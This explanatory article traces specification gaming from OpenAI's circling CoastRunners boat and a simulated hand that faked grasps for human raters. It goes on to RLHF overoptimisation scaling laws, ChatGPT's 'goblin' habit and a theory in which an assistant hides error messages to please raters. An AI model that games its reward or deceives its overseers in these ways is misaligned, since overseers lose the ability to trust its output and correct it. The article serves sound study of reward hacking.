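# OpenAI's early examples of specification gaming: the CoastRunners boat and the hand that seemed to grasp

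## 2016: a paper on AI accidents and a boat that would not finish its race

In December 2016 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published an account of an AI agent that its researchers had trained to steer a speedboat in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent drove the boat in circles in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

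The training method was reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game and receives numbers called rewards. The reward function computes these numbers from what the agent does. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking the next action, so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. According to *Universe* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the software behind the boat experiment, an agent usually starts by twitching at random and, over tens of millions of trials, comes to repeat whatever brought reward.

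The agent normally maximises a sum of rewards over time. If R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second and so on, the sum is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less unless γ is exactly 1, in which case all rewards count equally. The designer's intention enters this sum only so far as the rewards express it.

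Designers can seldom write their intention as a formula, so they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top, instead of stacking it.

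### Six ways for a reward to go wrong

Researchers had a name and a rough theory for this problem before the boat example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in June 2016, set out a research agenda on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. Dario Amodei, one of the lead authors, joined OpenAI the following month. He later told Robert Wiblin, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), that earlier writing on AI risk had seemed too abstract to act on, and that mainstream researchers thought the whole subject was about machines rising up against their makers.

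The paper names five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking, overseeing work that takes too much effort to check often, exploring safely during training, and coping with conditions unlike those of training. It illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. It also lists six sources of reward hacking.

Three of these concern the measure itself. With *partially observed goals*, the designer wants a clean office, but the robot has only an imperfect view of it, so the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess. The robot can then earn full reward by shutting its eyes. *Goodhart's law* is the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. Suppose a designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach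 use and cleaning are correlated under ordinary conditions, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation. *Feedback loops* are a special case of this, in which the measure amplifies itself. For example, if an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they get more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can turn into permanent dominance.

The remaining sources lie in the machinery that computes the reward. *Complicated systems* have more bugs, and an agent with more strategies available is more likely to find one that exploits a bug. (The authors note that it is possible to run arbitrary code from inside a game of Super Mario.) *Abstract rewards* arise when the goal is a concept, such as tidiness, that only a trained neural network can recognise. Such networks make serious errors on some inputs, and an agent may seek those inputs out. *Environmental embedding* means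 that something physical, such as a sensor, a chip or a person, has to compute the reward. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. A program playing a board game, for example, might interfere with the sensor that counts the score. If a human gives the reward, the agent would have an incentive to coerce that person, which the authors thought would be particularly hard to prevent.

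Most of this was thought experiment, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also included some real cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC. The paper conceded that these problems might not occur in the simple systems of the day, or that engineers might fix them during ordinary development, and it called for experiments that would cause them.

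### The lagoon

Jack Clark and Amodei described a real case six months later, on 21 December, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The case came from Universe, which OpenAI had released that month. Universe let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and sending keystrokes and mouse movements, so almost any existing game could serve as a training environment. RL also needs a reward, and Universe had no general way to extract one from each game's memory. Many games show a score, however, so a neural network read the digits off the screen and the software passed the result to the agent as its reward. Of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release, 100 came with reward functions.

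OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark that measured how well RL systems played racing games. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The score probably does reflect that goal when a person is trying to win the race.

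The trained agent drove to an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets and timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Clark recalled in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that Amodei found the behaviour. Amodei told Wiblin that the targets also give the boat a turbo boost. He said the researchers could not change the points rule, because it was part of the game's programming, and that circling was "the correct solution" given that rule.

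The boat never crossed the finish line, but the benchmark would have recorded a score 20 percent above human level, which looks like a success in a racing game. Someone had to watch the screen to find out that the boat wasn't finishing the race.

The post is short and omits most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment. It does not give the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, how many of them ended in the lagoon, the raw scores, or the number and skill of the human players used for comparison. The Universe announcement reports that RL worked on several racing games after "standard tricks" such as rescaling the rewards, but it does not mention CoastRunners. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only OpenAI's own report in its entry on the case, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, so the 20 percent figure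 rests on one sentence from the people who ran the experiment.

There is better evidence for the behaviour than for the figure. OpenAI published a screen recording, and a year later Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a toy version in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their boat moves around a looped track on a small grid and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Stepping back and forth over one tile earns as many points as driving laps. They trained two quite different RL algorithms on it, for a million steps per run with 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to step back and forth instead of completing the race. Leike and colleagues put the loophole there on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often real games contain one. But it does make it unlikely that the original boat's behaviour in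 the lagoon depended on a quirk of one algorithm.

### Why circling pays

In an example with invented numbers, each target is worth 10 points. A boat that races properly hits 40 targets and finishes after 120 seconds with 400 points, and its game is then over. A boat that heads for the lagoon gets there in 20 seconds with 60 points, then collects 30 more every 7 seconds.

| Invented example | Score if the clock stops at 120 seconds | Score if the clock stops at 300 seconds |
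|---|---|---|
| Finish the course | 400 | 400 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 480 | 1,260 |

The numbers in the middle column match OpenAI's 20 percent by design. The right-hand column matters more, because a circling boat keeps scoring after a boat that finished would have stopped. The obvious fix is a bonus for crossing the line, but it would have to exceed 80 points under the short time limit and 860 under the long one, so a designer who tuned it on short games would see the circling return in long ones. Fires and collisions affect this imaginary boat's score only by wasting time.

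The boat arrives at the lagoon through trial and error. A boat driving at random will occasionally hit a target, and training makes the actions that led to the hit more likely. When a target reappears a few seconds later, the boat can earn points again with nearly the same manoeuvre. Crossing the finishing line earns no points, so training does not reinforce heading towards it.

RL researchers had seen this failure before. Klassen (2016), in the university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The extra reward was an instance of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster.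 Klassen gives a simpler example in which every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns an extra 3. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this without limit, but it can earn the 100 points for reaching the goal only once.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs of this sort to a common fault and found a form of shaping that is free of it. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which works rather like height on a hillside. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

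F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ equal to 1, this is just the change in height. In Klassen's example Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a forward move earns an extra 3 and a backward move loses 3. Going there and back now nets −2, which is exactly what two moves cost before anyone added shaping. The same thing happens on any closed loop. For three states visited in turn, the extra rewards are

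(Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + (Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)) = 0,

because every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As Wiewiora put it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), no cycle of states brings a net benefit from the shaping. Ng and colleagues proved something stronger, that the best policies with the shaping are exactly the best policies without it. The reason is that the shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves their ranking as it was.

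The lagoon fails this test. The boat earns 30 invented points on a circuit that ends where it started, but the differences in height around such a circuit add up to zero for any Φ.

Whether potential-based shaping would have stopped the boat from circling depends on what the points for targets were, and the published accounts differ. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, which implies an underlying reward for finishing. OpenAI described the points as the game's own score and mentioned no separate reward for finishing. The 1999 theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with. If that reward was the CoastRunners score, circling was already the best policy and would have remained so after shaping. The researchers would have had to replace the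 score with a reward for finishing, and only then add shaping, with distance along the course as the potential. Their system was not set up for that because it took its reward from the digits on the screen.

### Only a designer's mistake?

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes, such as partial observation, that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They were anticipating the objection that a bad reward is just a blunder, which a more careful designer would have avoided and which holds no general lesson. If they are right, research can address those causes, which is better than relying on each designer to be careful.

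The sceptic has a good case about the boat. The researchers had assumed that the score was a good proxy, and a person playing for points instead of position might well have found the lagoon in an afternoon. The circling bicycle was already 18 years old, and the theorem was 17. Goodhart's law describes what happened, but it also describes nearly any failure of a proxy, so the fit doesn't count for much. Krakovna and colleagues themselves attribute such behaviour to how the task is specified, not to a flaw in the RL algorithm.

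The same authors also give the best reason to doubt that care is enough. A weaker algorithm may never find the intricate solution, and so may stay closer to what the designer wanted. A worse learner in the CoastRunners boat might have blundered along the course picking up targets, and the fault in the reward function would have stayed hidden. Amodei similarly told Wiblin that a small change in the reward can make a large change in the behaviour, which a person reading the reward function may not foresee. Leike and colleagues add that an agent gains reward by overcoming most other difficulties but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

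By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. The collection cannot show how common such failures are, because it leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong, but it does show that many different teams have run into the problem. Although the remedy is known, most successful uses of RL in robotics have relied on simpler kinds of shaping that lack the 1999 guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. The boat was an avoidable mistake, but the sceptic's remedy requires designers to foresee what a strong optimiser will find, which they have a poor record of doing.

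The invented game illustrates two of the ten technical defences that Amodei and colleagues sketched in their paper. Capping the total reward at 400 points would remove the advantage of circling, but it would not make finishing the race more rewarding than circling. Combining several rewards would work better, as long as one of them measured progress around the course.

In the December post, Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies of their own. An agent could learn from demonstrations by people playing the game. Nearly all of them would try to complete the course, so the agent would too. People could also give feedback, by judging the agent's attempts or sharing the controls. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this might have stopped the boat from going around in circles. The third remedy was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, since the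 goal in racing games is typically to finish. They did not report testing any of these remedies on the boat. They hoped that Universe would reveal new failures quickly, but by July 2017 OpenAI was already giving the project less emphasis. Amodei told Wiblin that this was because its many workers ran out of sync with one another, which machine learning handled badly. OpenAI later retired the software in favour of a successor called Retro.

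OpenAI took human feedback further than the other remedies, starting in 2017 with the experiments that produced the grasping hand. The method trains an agent on a learned reward, and Clark and Amodei had already seen a problem with learned rewards. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as a minor matter where the stakes are higher. They also warned that if a neural network extrapolates the reward, its errors could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable real-world goal.

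## 2017: learning the reward from human judgements, and the hand that seemed to grasp

Six months after the boat example, OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train an agent without a hand-written reward function. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and pick the better one, and a neural network learns from their choices what to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm and its results, and each laboratory put a summary on its website. Researchers now call the approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

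Learning the reward from human judgements suits goals that people can recognise but not easily define. Amodei told Wiblin that a goal like holding a good conversation is too complicated to program. A programmer will probably make an error trying to write all of it down, and a simpler version will leave out things that matter. A rater who saw the CoastRunners boat circling could have preferred clips in which it headed for the finish, whatever the score was.

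### Comparisons instead of a score

An RL agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. Christiano and colleagues had raters judge less than 1 percent of it and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements of the rest. Training is a loop:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulator, at random to begin with.
2. A rater sees two clips of its behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell".
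3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.
4. An RL algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts. The new policy behaves differently, which gives the raters new clips to judge.

The steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns. Amodei told Wiblin that this helps with the problem the boat had illustrated, where a slightly wrong reward leads to badly wrong behaviour. The raters keep seeing the behaviour that the current reward produces, and their next answers can correct the reward.

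Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let S₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and S₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is then

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

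Raters sometimes click the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50, or 71 percent, and no prediction can go above 95 percent, however large the difference in reward.

Training then fits the rewards to the raters' answers. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. The 10 percent allowance keeps the loss from any single choice below about 3, so one careless click can't distort the whole model.

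Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because they found it hard to score them consistently. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, though neither was consistently better on Atari games. The software normally trained three reward models and showed raters the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. The researchers called this a crude way to choose pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

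### What a few hours of judging achieved

To test the method, the researchers took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen so the agent couldn't learn the goal from it. They also ran a version with synthetic labels, in which a program answered each comparison by looking up which clip had earned more of the hidden reward.

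On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as hopping, walking and balancing a pendulum, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary RL on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels the method did slightly better than ordinary RL, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for steps toward success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they did better. The researchers had asked the raters to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The human results are less solid than the synthetic ones because they come from a single run per task, and on two of the eight tasks the rater was one of the researchers.

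Results on the seven Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better learning from human raters than the same RL algorithm did learning from the true score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, while the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because its short clips are confusing to judge. In DeepMind's summary of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system failed completely on Qbert and Breakout. The paper itself, however, reports substantial improvement on Breakout with synthetic labels, though never enough to match ordinary RL.

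The labelling was cheap. The paper estimates that about 5,000 comparisons take five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no standard reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in under an hour. It could do one after another, landing upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward roll by a factor that grew with height and two other quantities. The handwritten reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. DeepMind's summary gives the backflip as an example of what non-experts can teach, but the paper says that its authors supplied the feedback.

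Raters could also set a goal that conflicted with the game's score. Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The CoastRunners boat needed a similar change of goal. Amodei cautioned in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

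### Endless volleys in Pong

The paper also contains a case of reward hacking. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one version, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

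A policy reaches new situations as it improves, and a reward model trained only on early play has to extrapolate to them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that such a model captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues explain that it can overestimate the reward in situations on which it has no feedback, and training then pushes the agent towards those situations. In Pong, a beginner misses most balls and rarely wins a point. Early clips would therefore contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little that winning one is good, which may be why the reward model rated the volleys so highly.

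These runs used synthetic labels, so careless raters cannot be the explanation. The labelling program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so it would have picked a winning shot over a volley if it had compared the two. DeepMind's summary attributes the failure to human feedback stopping too early, but no human gave feedback in this experiment. The fault was a reward-model error, meaning that the reward model scores a behaviour differently from how its raters would judge it.

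Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Raters can then mark down the volleys once they appear in the clips, and the model can learn from that. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), supports this conclusion. It reports persistent reward hacking only in runs where the researchers had frozen the feedback. The researchers also tried demonstrations by people playing the game, the first remedy that Clark and Amodei had suggested for the boat, and found that demonstrations and comparisons together worked better than either alone.

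Atari games are small environments, though, and a rater can see most of what happens in them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better reward model can in principle fix failures of this kind, but says the approach's greatest weakness may be uncertainty about whether this is possible in practice.

### The hand in front of the object

In the robot hand case, the people judging the clips mistook a failed grasp for a successful one. OpenAI described the case in a couple of sentences and an animation in its post of 13 June 2017. The robot was supposed to grasp items, but instead it moved its manipulator, the part that grips, in front of the object, so that from the camera's position it appeared to be holding it. The researchers reported that they fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

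The post doesn't report how many comparisons were used, the success rate before or after the fix, or who the raters were. The paper doesn't mention the case and has no grasping task. Three years later Krakovna and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, gave the case one sentence in their article on specification gaming. They cited the paper as their source and added no figures, but the description of their animation makes clear that the hand was simulated. They treated the hand as an example of bad human feedback and listed poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate cause.

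The animation is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but it doesn't show how often. It also doesn't show how training produced the behaviour, so that has to be reconstructed from the algorithm in the paper.

Suppose a real grasp and a fake one look the same on camera. Raters who compare them will split about evenly or call a tie. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability that raters prefer either one is 50 percent, and the formula gives 50 percent only when the summed rewards are equal. The reward model therefore learns to score the two alike, and the agent learns whichever is easier.

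As an example with invented numbers, a clip might get a reward of 10 if it looks like a grasp and 0 if it doesn't. Early in training, the agent closes its fingers around the object in 1 attempt out of 20, while moving the hand in front of the object looks like a grasp in 12 out of 20. Trying for a real grasp then gets an average reward of 0.5, and faking one gets 6. Training makes the fake more frequent, and the agent practices real grasping less and less. The raters may also never have seen a real grasp. They would then have been choosing between a hand that seemed to hold the object and one that obviously didn't, and training would still have favored the fake.

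The agent did not need to know that there was a camera or a person behind it. It is fair to say the raters were tricked, but the agent would have kept the pose through trial and error simply because it earned reward.

This is a rater error, in which people approve of a behaviour that they would reject if they saw or understood all of it. The remedy for the Pong volleys does not work here, because another thousand comparisons through the same camera would split just as evenly. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' judgements perfectly would reward the fake grasp. In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model received numbers describing the robot's state instead of the camera picture. If the grasping task worked the same way, the model may have had enough information to tell a real grasp from a fake one, but training on the raters' labels would have led it to ignore the difference.

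| | Pong volleys | Grasping hand |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgements | A program that knew the true reward | People watching through a camera |
| What was wrong | The reward model's guesses about unfamiliar play | The judgements |
| Would more of the same feedback help? | Yes, if it covers the new behaviour | No |
| Remedy | Keep collecting comparisons during training | Give the raters a better view |

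The white lines were the right kind of fix because they helped raters see where the hand was. OpenAI mentions no change to the algorithm. Once raters can see that the hand is nowhere near the object, they reject those clips, the predicted reward falls, and training discourages the fake grasp it had reinforced. That the fix worked is also the best evidence that the raters' view caused the problem, though without success rates nobody outside the project can tell how well it worked.

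But somebody had to notice the trick first, which is harder than it was with the boat. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, whereas the people rating the hand were fooled even as they watched, because the fake looked right. Amodei suggested to The Register that people might give richer feedback in future, for example in words or by pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour. That could save a lot of rating time, but it would not have helped with the hand, since a rater who mistakes the fake for a grasp will point to the fake.

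The researchers knew that their raters couldn't see everything. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't see torques directly. In the pendulum task, the pendulum could end up off the side of the screen, so they asked contractors to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one in which they couldn't see it.

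They also instructed the contractors, on both the robotics tasks and the Atari games, to decide only on what "you actually witness in the clip". This is sensible because it stops raters from guessing what happened before the clip began or crediting an agent for an earlier lucky break. For a grasping task, however, it would mean relying on the misleading view. The paper documents this wording only for its own tasks, so the hand's raters may have had different instructions. The contractors also had a "can't tell" button, which removes a doubtful comparison from the data, but a rater has to suspect a problem before clicking it.

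The 2016 paper on AI accidents had already described part of this problem, which it called "partially observed goals", with the example of a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes so that it doesn't see the mess. In the grasping task, it was the raters who had an imperfect view, and the robot earned its reward by moving its hand into their line of sight. Other researchers later formally analysed the case where raters have an imperfect view.

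## 2019 to 2026: the same two errors in language models trained on human feedback

Two years after the robot hand, OpenAI applied the same method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, using a four-way version of the 2017 formula, and RL trained the language model to score well on the reward model. After 5,000 comparisons, the language model wrote happier or more descriptive prose, which raters preferred to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time.

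The researchers also added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The full reward for an answer is

R = r − λ ln(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the trained policy gives this answer, ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart. The penalty keeps the text coherent and varied. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, which guards against the failure behind the endless Pong volleys.

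### How far to trust a reward model

OpenAI soon measured what happens when that guard is weak. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and the method worked well. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

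The researchers then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked raters to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the ones it scored lower. This is overoptimisation, caused here by an error in the reward model, since the raters could see that the summaries were bad. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, but the largest reward model tested on this scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

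Clark and Amodei had warned of such "unnatural" regions of high reward in 2016. Neither they nor the 2017 paper gave developers a way to judge how much training was too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried to work that out. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, trained policies to score well on the proxies, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model. This design excludes rater error because the gold model's scores count as correct by definition.

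The gold score rose and then fell. For RL, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. A score of zero means no better than the starting policy. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is at ln d = 1, or d ≈ 2.7.

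| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

By d = 7.4 all the improvement is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimized further against them before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

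Their formula also gives an estimate of how much continued feedback, the 2017 remedy, would help. If developers split the training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than it would be with one round. In the example, a policy that reaches d = 7.4 in one round gains nothing, but one that reaches it in two rounds gains about 2.6. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

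Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which goes against the worry that stronger learners find more loopholes. But they compared only those two sizes, and they warned that their curves might break down for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fits well there, but so does a simple quadratic in d. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how many comparisons a given amount of training needs. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons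 and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the gain by only about 41 percent when data is the limit. The model closely fit their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large model instead of people. More labels do fix reward-model errors, as the Pong experiment suggested, but the returns diminish quickly.

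### The goblins

In a recent case, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The company compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

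Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted to reward goblins, so this looks like a reward-model error. It fits that category only loosely because the company does not explain whether the reward came from human judgements, a written rubric or something else. If the people who judged playfulness enjoyed the goblins, the reward model may have reproduced their judgements accurately.

Goblins also turned up in answers where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to training examples with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in examples without them. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit because the data included some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then,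 so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

The recycled answers match the feedback loops in the 2016 paper on AI accidents fairly well. The goblins' spread to other settings is new, since the boat, the Pong player and the hand all misbehaved in the setting where they earned their reward. Someone who had learned from those cases alone would have looked for goblins only under the Nerdy personality.

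### Raters who take shortcuts

Rater error also appeared in the first experiments with text. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise as well as to continue stories. After 60,000 comparisons, it copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time when summarising news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news, though they liked the first three sentences of the article even better.

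The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. In samples of 30, the researchers found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. So copying was partly a sensible response to the instructions, but that doesn't explain why raters ranked it above good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

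As with the hand, raters approved of something that looked like success. But the hand's raters had a poor view, while these raters could have read the whole article, so a visual aid like the white lines would not have helped them. Stiennon and colleagues instead gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

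The copying episode also complicates the 2017 advice to collect feedback throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues followed that advice, and raters judged the summaries better as a result. But labels arrived so quickly that they often detected bad rating only after the reward model had been trained on it. They recommended collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues did.

### A theory of raters who see only part

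*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happens. The paper mentions the robot hand as an early instance, but its main example is an AI assistant that installs software. The assistant can hide error messages, so a rater who sees a clean log has to guess whether the installation worked. If raters guess optimistically, the assistant learns to hide the errors.

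In the theory, each course of behaviour has a true value G. A rater who sees only part of the behaviour forms a belief about the rest and uses it to assign the behaviour an apparent value G_obs. The rater compares behaviours by G_obs, so with unlimited comparisons RLHF selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, even if its average G is low. The rater overestimates a behaviour when G_obs is greater than G and underestimates it when G_obs is less than G, in each case by the difference between the two.

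Lang and colleagues proved that if the selected policy is worse than the truly best one, it must do at least one of two things. It may increase the average overestimation, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may pay a cost to reduce the average underestimation, which they call overjustification. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

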